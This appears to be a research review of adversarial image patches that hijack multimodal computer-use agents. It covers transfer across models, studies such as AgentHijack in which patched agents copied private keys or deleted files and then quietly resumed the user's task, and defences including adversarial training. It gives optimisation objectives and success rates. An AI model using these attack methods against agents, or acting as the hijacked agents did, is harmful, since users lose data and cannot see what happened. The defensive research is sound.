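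The size of a picture on a web page changes too, because websites specify widths in page units, which the browser converts to screen pixels using the display scaling and the user's zoom level. If the 900-pixel Bluesky picture were 450 units wide on a screen set to 200% scaling, it would take up 450 screen pixels on a 1,920-pixel-wide monitor at 100%. Shrinking the screenshot to a width of 1,120 pixels would then leave the picture about 260 pixels wide instead of 311, so it would span about eight 32-pixel squares instead of nearly ten.

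Aichberger and colleagues used a single screen size, as did Seip and Hein. Ran and Zhao included desktop, web and phone screens, but they optimised a new set of changes for each screenshot. These experiments do not show how a finished patch performs when the resolution or display scaling changes.

Researchers could test whether a patch survives these changes by making two patches from the same picture, with the same backbone, optimisation budget and harmless command. They would optimise one for a single size without compression and the other for random sizes and compression settings. They would then upload both to private test accounts and show the processed copies on screens 1,920, 2,560 and 3,840 pixels wide, at 100%, 125%, 150% and 200% scaling. Wallpapers would need separate tests on screens of different shapes. With 100 trials in each condition, the margin of error would be at most about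 ten percentage points.

The researchers would need to save the image after every step and give each version to the model, scaled to the same final size. A drop in the attack's success rate between two versions would show which step weakened the patch. Display scaling usually moves a picture as well as resizing it, so they would also need trials that keep the picture's top left corner at the same point in the model's input. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a patch failed because it was resized or because it moved.

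## Whether a patch works on agents built on other models

Moving or resizing a patch changes the pixels that reach the model. A different backbone model can receive the same pixels but process them with weights the patch was not tuned to. How much this matters depends on how the victim's backbone is related to the models the attacker used to optimise the patch. It may be one of those models, a relative of one (such as a version that another company has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own data), an unrelated open-weight model, or a closed commercial model.

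The table sorts the results of attacks on agents into these four cases. Aichberger and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output exactly matches the target text. Han and colleagues count a browser click on the attacker's item. Seip and Hein count a choice of the attacker's product, under instructions that asked for an action without reasoning. Their models chose that product 20% to 23% of the time without any attack.

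| Victim's backbone | Study | Models tested | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the optimisation | Aichberger and colleagues | Three Llama 3.2 models | 91 to 100 |
| Included in the optimisation | Seip and Hein | Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL | 62.0 to 76.1 |
| Relative | Aichberger and colleagues | A fourth Llama 3.2 model | 0 |
| Relative | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL and OS-Atlas, one test | 14.11 and 19.17 |
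| Relative | Han and colleagues | Six pairs of related models | 81.2 to 93.5 |
| Relative | Seip and Hein | Three fine-tuned models | 80.0 to 82.0 |
| Relative | Seip and Hein | Cosmos-Reason2, also fine-tuned | 35.0 |
| Unrelated, open | Zhang and colleagues | Every pair involving LLaVA | 0.00 |
| Unrelated, open | Han and colleagues | Four pairs of models | 4.5 to 23.8 |
| Closed | Seip and Hein | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano | Close to the rate without an attack |

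### One patch for several models

An attacker can optimise a single patch for agents built on several models. Aichberger and colleagues made one wallpaper patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision: the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned 90-billion-parameter model. The optimisation took about 74,000 steps, compared with 20,000 for a wallpaper patch on one model.

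The joint patch made all three models write the memory-exhausting program every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its lowest score in any condition was 0.91. On the instruction-tuned 11-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.95 for unseen requests and screens, while the patch made for that model alone scored 0.89. Making the patch work on two more models therefore took the attacker more computing time but did not make it less reliable.

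Those three models come from one developer and are similar. Seip and Hein optimised a single product photo on Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, which three different companies developed. The models chose the attacker's product 5 to 24 percentage points less often than with photos made for each model separately, with the largest drops on Kimi-VL. The photo's budget was only 8 levels, which leaves little room for changes that work on all three models, so a larger budget might reduce the drop. Neither study optimised a picture on more than three models, and it is unclear how many more a single picture could cover.

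### Relatives of a model the attacker has

Aichberger and colleagues also tried their joint patch on Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, the version of the largest model without instruction tuning. The patch scored 0.00 at every temperature, over more than 9,000 outputs. It made the target program slightly more likely, but not enough for the model to produce it. The failure is striking because the optimisation had included the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

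However, all those outputs came from one patch, so they are strong evidence that this patch fails but much weaker evidence that others would. The fourth model is also an unusual target, because few developers would build an agent on a model without instruction tuning when a tuned version is available.

Most other tests on related models found much higher success rates. Han and colleagues optimised images on one model and tested them on a later release or a close variant. Images made for CogVLM worked on CogAgent in 93.5% of cases, and images made for Phi-3 Vision worked on Phi-3.5 Vision in 88.3%. The lowest rate was 81.2%, from LLaVA-1.5 to ShareGPT4V. WebMirage averaged about 90% on the models it was optimised for, so the images lost little effectiveness on related models.

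Seip and Hein took photos made to attack Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V and tested them on four versions of those models that others had fine-tuned. On three of the four, the success rate changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. On Cosmos-Reason2, NVIDIA's version of Qwen3-VL, it fell by 37 points when the agent was instructed to reason and by 46 when it was not. Seip and Hein infer that how much of the weakness a fine-tuned model inherits depends on how much the extra training changed it. That is plausible, but a developer can't work out from four models how much training would be enough to protect one.

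Chameleon's results look weaker. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, patches made for Qwen2-VL worked 14.11% of the time on OS-Atlas, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL, and patches made for OS-Atlas worked on Qwen2-VL 19.17% of the time. But Chameleon was never very reliable on these models. Patches optimised on Qwen2-VL had an average success rate of only 16.6% on that same model across six websites. The low transfer rates therefore reflect the difficulty of Chameleon's task, which involves an exact web address and a moving picture, more than a barrier between the two models.

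### Unrelated open models

Patches mostly fail to transfer between unrelated models. LLaVA-1.5 differs from the Qwen2-VL family in architecture and training data, and no Chameleon patch made for either worked on the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture are a natural barrier to transfer. WebMirage did somewhat better, with success rates of 4.5% from Phi-3 Vision to LLaVA-1.5 and 23.8% from LLaVA-1.5 to OpenFlamingo.

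Researchers found this problem before anyone made patches for computer-use agents. According to Aichberger and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images did not work on models other than those used to make them. Their result concerned models that join a ready-made vision encoder, which turns a picture into image tokens, to a language model. Rando and colleagues found the same limit in early-fusion models, which process images and text together from the start. Aichberger and colleagues treat transfer to models not used in making the patch as an open problem and think newer methods may improve transfer.

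### Why commands fail to transfer

The toy model from the beginning shows how a patch can influence an unrelated model without controlling it. The attacker shifts each pixel value in the direction that raises the score under the known weights. On another model, the same shift raises the score if the corresponding weight has the same sign and lowers it if the sign is opposite. If the weights are of similar size and the signs agree for 95% of the pixel values, as they might in a lightly fine-tuned version of the known model, the patch keeps 90% of its effect. If the signs agree for 51%, it keeps only 2%. With three million values, that is still about 35 times the effect of random noise, but it may be far too little to produce a command.

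Han and colleagues' images made the attacker's command more likely on every unrelated model they tested, even though the agent usually clicked elsewhere. If their likelihood figures are averages per token, as in their loss function, images made for Phi-3 Vision raised the typical probability of a token in that command from about 28% to 41% on LLaVA-1.5. On a relative of the attacked model, MiniCPM-V 2.5, the corresponding rise was from about 29% to 89%.

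Related models often share a vision encoder, or start from the same encoder and change it little. A pattern that the encoder turns into misleading image tokens in one model then produces similar tokens in the other. But for the patch to work on both, their language models also have to react to those tokens in the same way. LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3 Vision both use encoders from CLIP, a widely used family of public image models, but WebMirage's images made for one rarely worked on the other.

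Models also divide images differently. LLaVA-1.5 resizes a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares 14 pixels wide, while Qwen2-VL keeps much more of the original resolution and produces one image token for each square 28 pixels wide. The same patch can therefore reach the two models at different sizes and on different grids, and resizing or shifting a patch makes it less effective even on a single model. None of these studies measured this effect separately. It can't explain the failure on the fourth Llama model, which divides images the same way as its instruction-tuned version.

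Attacks also transfer more often when they only have to make the click miss the correct element than when they have to move it to a chosen one. Ran and Zhao optimised changes to a screenshot on either OS-Atlas or UGround and tested them on the other model. Moving the click to a chosen element worked in 3.37% of cases in one direction and 8.71% in the other, compared with 44.9% and 62.7% on the models the changes were made for. Making the click miss the correct element worked in 17.01% and 38.56% of cases on the other model.

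A cruder attack in the same experiments ignored the coordinates and pushed the model's internal representation of the image away from the original. When optimised on UGround, it made OS-Atlas miss 54.72% of the time, almost as often as when the researchers optimised it on OS-Atlas itself. When optimised on OS-Atlas, it made UGround miss only 14.16% of the time. At least sometimes, then, disrupting how one model represents an image disrupts another model almost as much, while control over the exact output does not transfer.

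A long command may transfer less reliably than a click, even between related models. WebMirage had to get only about ten tokens right on average. Han and colleagues' figures for the related models imply a typical probability of 81% to 89% for each correct token. At those probabilities, a model sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce the first study's 33-token program in full between 0.1% and 2.4% of the time. At temperature 0, the model could still reproduce it in full if every correct token remained the most probable one. These percentages are rough estimates based on averages.

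### Altered images that mislead closed models

Altered images can also mislead closed models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 without access to their weights. They optimised their images on several public CLIP models. A CLIP model turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when a caption fits a picture.

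The attacker starts from a source picture s, which people will see, and chooses a target t, which can be another picture or a phrase. The optimisation then looks for an image x that

maximises Σ sim( f(x), f(t) )  subject to ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the CLIP models f, and sim measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers usually set ε to 8/255 and ran 15,000 steps, randomly distorting the image along the way so that the result would depend less on details of the CLIP models. They deliberately used no new technique, to show how little an attacker needs.

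In one test, they altered eight photographs of famous historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times about each photograph whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. In another test, they altered portraits of ten celebrities to resemble one another. As with the clicks, the attack caused errors more often than it produced the attacker's chosen answer. Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed to name the real person in at least 84% of cases, but Grok named the attacker's chosen person in 54.4% and Gemini in 22.2%.

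Other methods give similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that images meant to look like a chosen target succeeded 69.20% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% of the time on Claude 4.7. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

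Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and earlier failures to what the attacker is trying to change. Models with different architectures learn to represent what a picture shows in similar ways, so an image that looks like a dog to one model tends to look like one to others. Images that carry instructions or break a model's safety training transfer unreliably. Their results therefore don't contradict the earlier failures, in which patches were meant to force commands.

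The results of Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Seip and Hein, who tried a CLIP-based attack in their clothing shop. Their four open-weight models chose the attacker's product in 19.7% of trials with the attack and 20.7% with unaltered photos. Seip and Hein conclude that such changes do not carry over from CLIP to these models. But their attack added favourable qualities to a small photo within a larger screenshot, and all five products already suited the request. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues mostly showed the model the altered picture at full size, chose sources and targets by hand, and used several CLIP models at once. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

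### Whether a false perception is enough to choose an action

If an agent's job is to choose by appearance, an attacker may only need to make it misperceive an image. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed models a $50 watch next to a $440 Casio and asked which to buy. Every model recommended the Casio, but all of them switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its picture to resemble a Rolex. An agent with permission to shop could make the same mistake and place an order.

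To find the limits of such attacks, the researchers imagine an attacker who completely controls what the model sees in a picture, and a model that responds honestly and helpfully to what it sees. Even this attacker could not make a model with access to current news answer "who died today?" with the name of a living billionaire, because no picture makes that an honest answer. Any real attack that works only by changing the model's perception has at least the same limits.

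The same reasoning applies to the user who wants tmux installed. The attacker might make the agent see the illustration beside the instructions as a penguin or a company logo, but neither gives an honest agent a reason to copy the user's private key. The attacker could instead try to make the illustration look like a sign with written instructions, making the patch a hidden version of a visible injection. But an embedding mostly captures the gist of an image and probably would not convey a file path or a web address letter by letter.

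An agent might mistake a picture for a "Continue" button and click on it. If the picture linked to the attacker's website, the attacker would then control the whole page the agent sees, without having forced the model to output any particular token. This is speculation, and if the agent has a list of page elements, the list would still describe the item as a picture.

Text on the screen also makes it harder for a patch to work on other models. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered only the photographs in screenshots of news articles, the attack failed on every model they tested, probably because the models could read the words. They had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text. Pictures of medicine boxes, which have large lettering, needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. A seller who controls one product photo can't alter the name, price and reviews beside it, and an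 agent that reads them has a good chance of noticing that a $50 watch isn't the Rolex it appears to be in the photo.

### Tests on closed agents

Two published results come closest to a test of optimised patches on a closed computer-use agent of 2026. In the first, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch". They had replaced one product's photo with a picture of a candy watch, altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors. An altered picture can therefore work as a small part of a busy page, but this is a single example, and Atlas only gave advice and bought nothing.

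Second, Seip and Hein tried to transfer photos made for their three open models to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano, but the attacker's product did only about as well as it did without an attack. Both are small, cheap models, and a test using only one set of three source models is weak evidence that they are safe.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested whether images made to fool one deepfake detector, a model that judges whether a picture is real or generated, also fool others. It covered all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better when two detectors shared a backbone or training data, but which similarity mattered most depended on the attack. A detector that resisted images made on one detector could still be vulnerable to images made on another. Deepfake detectors have a far simpler task than agents, but testing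 an agent only with patches made on one model could likewise make it look more robust than it is.

An attacker can also try many images against a closed model through its public interface before releasing one. If each image had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who tried a hundred would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked. A low transfer rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks unless it is zero, and the experiments so far can't distinguish zero from a small rate.

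### Which agents are exposed

People are most exposed if their agents run on popular open-weight models or closely related ones. Seip and Hein name Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, whose developers trained them on interface screenshots and license them for commercial use. They describe Qwen3-VL as the most widely deployed of the models they attacked. Developers have specialised models such as UI-TARS and EvoCUA for operating interfaces. UI-TARS-7B-DPO and OS-Atlas are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL.

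Fine-tuning such a model and keeping the result private may not protect a company from these attacks. Seip and Hein's photos worked on most of the fine-tuned versions without any access to their weights, so an attacker may only need to guess the base model. Optimising a photo on all three base models removes much of that guesswork. One such photo produced the correct choice on SEA-LION, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, 74.9% of the time in the setting without reasoning. The earlier estimate of how many users a patch could reach should therefore include these private versions in the share with a vulnerable backbone, though the evidence for including them is weaker for attacks that force a long command.

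Larger or newer open models offer some protection at best. When Seip and Hein made new photos for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it chose the attacker's product 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the instructions. Qwen3.5, a later generation, chose it 65% to 68% of the time. Both ranges are lower than most results for the smaller Qwen3-VL models, but the researchers had not adjusted the optimisation for the 32-billion-parameter model and expect that more steps would make the attack more successful.

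By contrast, users of closed agents have reason to worry that a malicious image could make the agent misjudge a product or a person, but there is little evidence so far that one could make it open a terminal.

### A test across all four cases

To settle whether patches work across models, researchers would test the same harmless goals on every kind of backbone. They would make one group of patches to force a short command, such as opening a blank test page, another to force a longer command, and a third to make the agent choose one product over similar ones. They would also test CLIP-based images on the product choice. All the images would appear at full size in the position used for training, so that layout or scaling could not cause a failure.

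The patches would need to come from at least ten different sets of source models, with ten patches for each set and goal. The number of patches matters more here than the number of screens, because a thousand trials of one patch are weak evidence about whether another will work. If none of 100 independently made patches worked on a given agent, the share of such patches that work would probably be below 3%. The researchers would report the best set of source models for each target agent as well as the average, and compare every result with the unaltered picture and with random noise of the same strength.

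To measure how fine-tuning affects whether a patch works, researchers would train one open model further in stages and test the same patches after each stage. They would also run the patches on current closed agents through the developers' own computer-use tools, with the developers' permission and the usual safeguards switched on.

If patches made using any set of open models could force commands on closed agents, keeping weights private would no longer protect those agents, and the potential victims would grow from users of a few open models to almost everyone with an agent. If only the attacks on product choices transferred, closed agents would mainly need protection against dishonest sellers. If modest fine-tuning stopped the commands from working, even companies that build on open models could easily avoid the more serious attack.

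## Whether a hijacked model output becomes a real action

Even when a patch works on the victim's backbone, it only produces text, which may not lead to the action the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to run a command that copies the user's private key. The model may write that command in the middle of a paragraph about the web page, where the action parser doesn't recognise it. Or the parser may accept the command, but the agent types it into a search box because the browser is still the active window.

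Most studies of patches that force commands stop counting at the text. In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues also checked what happened on the computer.

### Text, parsed action and real effect

Each trial in AgentHijack combined a harmful objective, a web page containing the patch and an ordinary task from the user. Five of the 15 objectives were to breach confidentiality, for example by copying the private key or the browser's cookies to another file. Five were to tamper with the system, for example by overwriting a script or adding an unauthorised shortcut to the terminal's settings. The other five were to make something unavailable, for example by deleting a folder of course notes or stopping the VPN service.

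The two web pages imitated a GitHub project page and a blog post on CSDN, a Chinese developer community. The user's four tasks were to write a "ready" message, record a marker summarising the page, create a work log and record the installed version of Python. This gives 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 combinations. The researchers ran each combination once on each of five backbones, for 600 cases in total.

Two of the backbones, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, are general-purpose models that the researchers connected to the computer through an adapter. The other three, Aguvis-7B, EvoCUA-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, belong to publicly released agents for operating interfaces. The researchers optimised the patches for the backbone under attack and displayed them at the exact position used in training, because shifted patches did not work.

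A case counted as a text hit if the model's output contained the complete target command. It counted as a parsed action if the parser's result matched a template of opening a terminal and then entering the target command. To detect a real effect, a program checked the virtual machine at the end of the run, for example for the copied key file. The table gives the percentage of cases that met each criterion.

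| Backbone | Target text | Parsed action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All five | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

There were 507 text hits, 282 parsed actions and 122 real effects. The overall real-effect rate of 20.3% describes no single agent well, because Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 real effects and the rate for the other four backbones together is only 11.5%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the attacker's text most reliably but produced no real effects, so ranking the agents by text hits would wrongly rate it the most dangerous.

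The patches' optimised content caused the real effects. When Liu and colleagues replaced a patch with a piece of an ordinary screenshot, the agents did not carry out the attacker's objective. Random patches did not reliably produce the target text either.

These figures also help refine the estimate that 800 captures by vulnerable agents would produce 300 victims, which assumed that half of all correctly written programs have their intended effect. In AgentHijack, about one in four text hits had a real effect. At that rate, producing 300 victims would take about 1,700 captures. For an agent like the one built on Qwen3.5-4B, where the ratio was 63%, it would take fewer than 700.

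Even a real effect can fall short of what the attacker wants. For the confidentiality objectives, the check tested whether the secret had been copied to another place on the same machine. The attacker would still have to get that copy off the machine, which takes another command that could also fail.

### Where the commands got lost

The agents failed in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations, malformed fragments or incomplete commands, which its parser could not turn into the intended action. EvoCUA-8B tended to keep inspecting and describing the page without acting. Both Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B reliably reproduced the target from a single screenshot, but in live runs it clicked in the wrong places, repeated interface actions and drifted from the task.

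The behaviour of UI-TARS-1.5-7B suggests the parser didn't cause the whole drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. The text hits may come from offline tests, so in some cases the model may never have written the command during the live run.

The second drop, from parsed actions to real effects, happens on the computer. Keystrokes go to the active window, so a command doesn't run if it is typed before the terminal has opened or after another window has come to the front. Liu and colleagues also mention actions in the wrong order, missing privileges and other constraints of the environment. EvoCUA-8B lost the most cases at this stage, with only 8 of its 60 parsed actions having the intended effect. Its tendency to look before acting can't easily explain this, because in those 60 cases it had already output the malicious action in a form the parser accepted.

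All four of the user's tasks required the agent to open a terminal and write something there, which probably raised the rates for parsed actions and real effects. The agent already had to open a terminal, which is the first half of the attacker's template. A terminal command is also a more natural output for a model doing such a task than for one comparing hotel prices. But the user's own terminal work may have made it easier for the agent to return to the original task. The net effect is unknown because every task involved a terminal, and the 20.3% figure could be much too high for agents that shop or answer emails.

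Some of these losses are failures of skill, so they might shrink as agents improve. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with visible injections, which were placed in forum posts, chat messages and shared files. When agents started directly at the page with the injection, they attempted the harmful task in up to 92.5% of cases, but no agent completed it in more than 66.2%. The paper attributes many of the failures to limited ability, not to resistance. When the agents had to find their own way to the injection, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the harmful task in 83% of cases. The newer Opus 4.6, which has stronger defences, did so in 50%.

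Greater skill in the agent may help a patch less than it helps a written instruction. An agent that has adopted an instruction as its goal can notice that a command went to the wrong window and try again. A patch that forces a fixed string doesn't necessarily give the agent such a goal, so the agent may return to the user's task at the next screenshot. Of the two Qwen models, the larger had fewer text hits, parsed actions and real effects, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that larger models are more dangerous.

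### Clicks that fit the user's task

A hijacked output becomes a real action much more easily if the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. In WebMirage, for example, the attacker wants the agent to click on a particular item. To achieve this, Han and colleagues optimise the image only for the part of the model's output that the agent executes.

The researchers compared WebMirage with three earlier methods, which they adapted to the same goal. Chameleon and the method of Wu and colleagues use altered images, while EIA adds a written instruction to the item's text. The researchers ran two research agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, on public websites. They also used VisualWebArena, a test environment with its own shopping site, where they tried two ways of presenting the page to the agent. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the browser made the intended click.

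| Agent | WebMirage | Chameleon | Wu and colleagues' method | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| WebVoyager | 85.4 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 96.2 | 18.4 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes | 95.8 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Average | 91.9 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 6.4 |

WebMirage's lead shows how much an attacker gains by designing for the whole path to the browser, but the earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they were built for other goals. Han and colleagues say that Chameleon performs poorly partly because it optimises for the model's full output, including text that the agent later discards. That can't be the main reason, because WebMirage still averaged 70.4% when they made it optimise for the full output too. WebMirage's handling of changing labels and neighbouring items probably explains more of the difference.

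The researchers measured the 91.9% on page versions they had used in the optimisation, and on tasks that the agent completed correctly without the attack. The attack also depended on the user wanting the kind of item the attacker was promoting. When the attacker's item was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases, so a manipulated guitar photo will rarely divert an agent that is shopping for a carpet.

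A click on a product does no harm until the agent pays for it, so Han and colleagues let SeeAct continue to the end of the task and counted how often it completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider. The success rate fell only from 90.0% for clicks to 86.9% for completed tasks. In 265 runs, the agent clicked on the attacker's item but did not finish the task. Login requirements stopped 115 of these runs, pop-ups 84 and network problems 41. The agent strayed from the item on its own in only 25 runs, about one in 300 of those with a successful click.

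This loss is small compared with AgentHijack, where more than half of the parsed actions had no real effect. In WebMirage, the attacker only has to control one decision, the click. The agent has then found a product, and it carries out the remaining steps because the user asked it to buy one. In AgentHijack, every step towards the private key leads away from the user's task, and the agent can return to that task at any point.

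These results may not carry over to current agents. The six backbones are LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, MiniCPM-o, Phi-3 Vision, Qwen2-VL and CogVLM. Qwen2-VL, for example, is several generations older than the Qwen3.5 models in AgentHijack. The white-box setting is realistic for open-source agents, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do to a closed product.

### Whole programs and single actions

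How much an attacker can achieve with one hijacked output depends on what the agent's software accepts. The agent that Aichberger and colleagues attacked accepts whole programs, so a patch that makes the model output a five-command program only has to work once.

With an agent that takes one action at a time, the same sequence needs five hijacked outputs, and each can fail. The later ones are probably harder to get because the first action changes the screen. A new browser window may cover the wallpaper that contains the patch. If the patch is still visible, it now has to produce a different command. An attacker could optimise the patch for several screens with a different target on each, but this is harder than forcing one fixed text.

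Code also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the model receives no new screenshot until the program has finished. If one command goes wrong, for example because the browser opens slowly, the model can't correct the remaining commands. It is still unknown how often such programs work on different machines.

Even an agent that can't run code can achieve some harmful goals with a single action. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with Chameleon on a copy of the music site NetEase Cloud Music, in an isolated network. They asked an agent built on UI-TARS-7B-DPO to open the first recommended playlist. It did so with the original pictures on the page, but when one picture carried the patch, it immediately opened a promotional website instead. The agent controlled the browser without human help, so the patch led to a real action and not just a hijacked output. But the researchers tested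 only one task on one site and gave no success rate for it.

UI-TARS-7B-DPO is related to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which never completed the attacker's objective in AgentHijack. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but their results are consistent with the idea that a hijacked agent completes a short action more easily than a sequence of actions. Opening a website took one command, while AgentHijack required the agent to open a terminal, bring it to the foreground and type into it correctly.

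An attacker can do less with an agent that can only click, but a misplaced click is easier to cause. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds visible decoy icons to a screenshot and counts as successful if the predicted click misses the correct element. Its successful examples include clicks by UI-TARS-1.5-7B and EvoCUA-8B, the two models with the fewest real effects in AgentHijack. An agent that rarely completes a forced command may therefore still be easy to misdirect. Most wrong clicks only waste time, and the damage from the others depends on the agent's permissions.

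Researchers could isolate the effect of the action format by giving one model two sets of standing instructions, one that allows whole programs and one that allows a single action per output. They would optimise patches for the same harmless goal under both sets and check the state of the computer afterwards. AgentHijack can't provide this comparison because its agents differ in their models as well as their software. The comparison matters more now that OpenAI recommends scripts for agents built on GPT-6 Astra, since an attacker gains more from a single success against an agent that accepts scripts.

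### When the agent still finishes the user's task

In one of the successful AgentHijack runs, the agent was helping a user install tmux. When it reached the page with the patch, it opened a terminal with a keyboard shortcut and entered the attacker's command, which copied a file into the attacker's folder. It then resumed the installation as if nothing had happened. Liu and colleagues report that the agent resumed the user's task in some of the successful cases, but they don't say how many.

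A user who judges the agent by its results would have no reason to suspect an attack after such a run, because tmux is installed and works. The terminal window wouldn't look suspicious either, since installing tmux requires one. A developer who monitors only the agent's task completion rate would also miss the attack. Failed hijacks may be easier to notice, because they can leave the agent clicking at random or typing a command into a web page.

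Coding agents under attack often take a harmful action and still complete the user's task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested attacks through skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. The attacks succeeded at a substantial rate even in runs where the agent fully completed the user's task.

The agent's own account of its work may not help the user notice a wrong action. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant asked for a large latte, and the agent put a medium one in the cart while stating in its reasoning that it had added a large one. Most participants relied mainly on this reasoning to follow what the agent was doing. No attack caused the latte error, but a hijacked agent's summary could be just as wrong. The 2026 contest for written attacks made concealment part of the goal, and Dziemian and colleagues found that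 agents often concealed the attack.

A log of the agent's actions would contain the attacker's command, but a person would have to read the log to notice it. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in three user studies that plain action logs were cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

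People also tend to check less carefully when nothing seems wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden error. The flawed code passed all the checks the participants could see, and they fixed the error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified faulty code when a visible check failed.

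The comparison with a hijacked agent is imperfect. The participants had to find subtle mistakes in the requested code, whereas an experienced user who read a command that copies a private key would notice it. But the participants knew to look in that code. After the tmux installation, the requested work contains no mistakes, so the user would have to look for an unrelated action.

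## Whether defences can stop patches without harming the agent

Users who get the result they asked for rarely check what else the agent did, so protection against patches has to come mainly from the agent's software. Developers can try to make the underlying model resistant to altered pixels, or they can assume that some patch will succeed and limit what a hijacked agent can do.

The best argument for a resistant model is that some attacks stay close to the user's request. If a patch makes a shopping agent buy one guitar instead of another, the agent does nothing it isn't allowed to do, so permission rules that allow the intended purchase also allow the hijacked one. The best argument for restrictions is that they work even against attacks nobody foresaw. An agent without access to a private key can't copy it, even if a patch, a pop-up or a mistake leads it to try.

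### Training a model on altered screens

In adversarial training, developers alter the training pictures as an attacker would and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. They look for weights θ that

minimise E[ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is a screenshot, y is the correct output, L is the loss and E is the average over the training examples. The maximum stands for the attacker, who looks for the most damaging change δ within the budget ε. If that search takes ten gradient steps, training needs about eleven times as much computing as usual. Ten steps are also few compared with the 600 that the quickest patches in the first study took, so the model trains against a weaker attacker than it may meet.

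Making a model resist patches also makes it miss fine detail. Suppose a model still answers correctly when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 25 brightness levels. It must then give the same answer for any two screens that differ by no more than 50 levels at any pixel, because a picture halfway between them is within 25 levels of both. It therefore can't read a pale grey label that is 40 levels darker than its white background, since it must give the same answer when the label is missing. Shrinking the screenshot makes this worse. If the software averages every three pixels across into one, a line that is one pixel wide and 120 levels darker than its background becomes only 40 levels darker. Hint text in empty boxes, disabled buttons and thin borders can easily have such low contrast.

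If an attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, a fully resistant model would lose only contrasts of up to 16 levels, which matter little on most screens. But the attacker chooses the limit, and both Chameleon and AgentHijack used about 32 levels. A developer may not need complete resistance, though. It might be enough to stop patches from forcing a command, even if they could still confuse the model about part of the screen, and the model should lose less detail that way.

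A cheaper variant retrains only the vision encoder. Aichberger and colleagues cite an example, *Robust CLIP* by Schlarmann and colleagues. The new encoder φ learns to represent an altered picture almost as the original encoder φ₀ represented the unaltered one:

minimise E[ max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This needs no labelled examples or changes to the language model. The problem with pale labels remains, because the language model can't tell two screens apart if the encoder represents them the same way. The Chameleon and WebMirage defence tests did not include a model trained in either of these ways, so they don't show how much text or how many buttons such a model would miss.

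### Changing the picture before the model receives it

An agent can also compress the picture, blur it or add random noise before passing it to the backbone. This takes very little computation and works with any model. Several attacks lost most of their effect after compression or blur that the attacker had not prepared for. Aichberger and colleagues expected such changes to weaken patches but also to make the screen parser and the backbone less accurate, and they left measuring this trade-off to future work.

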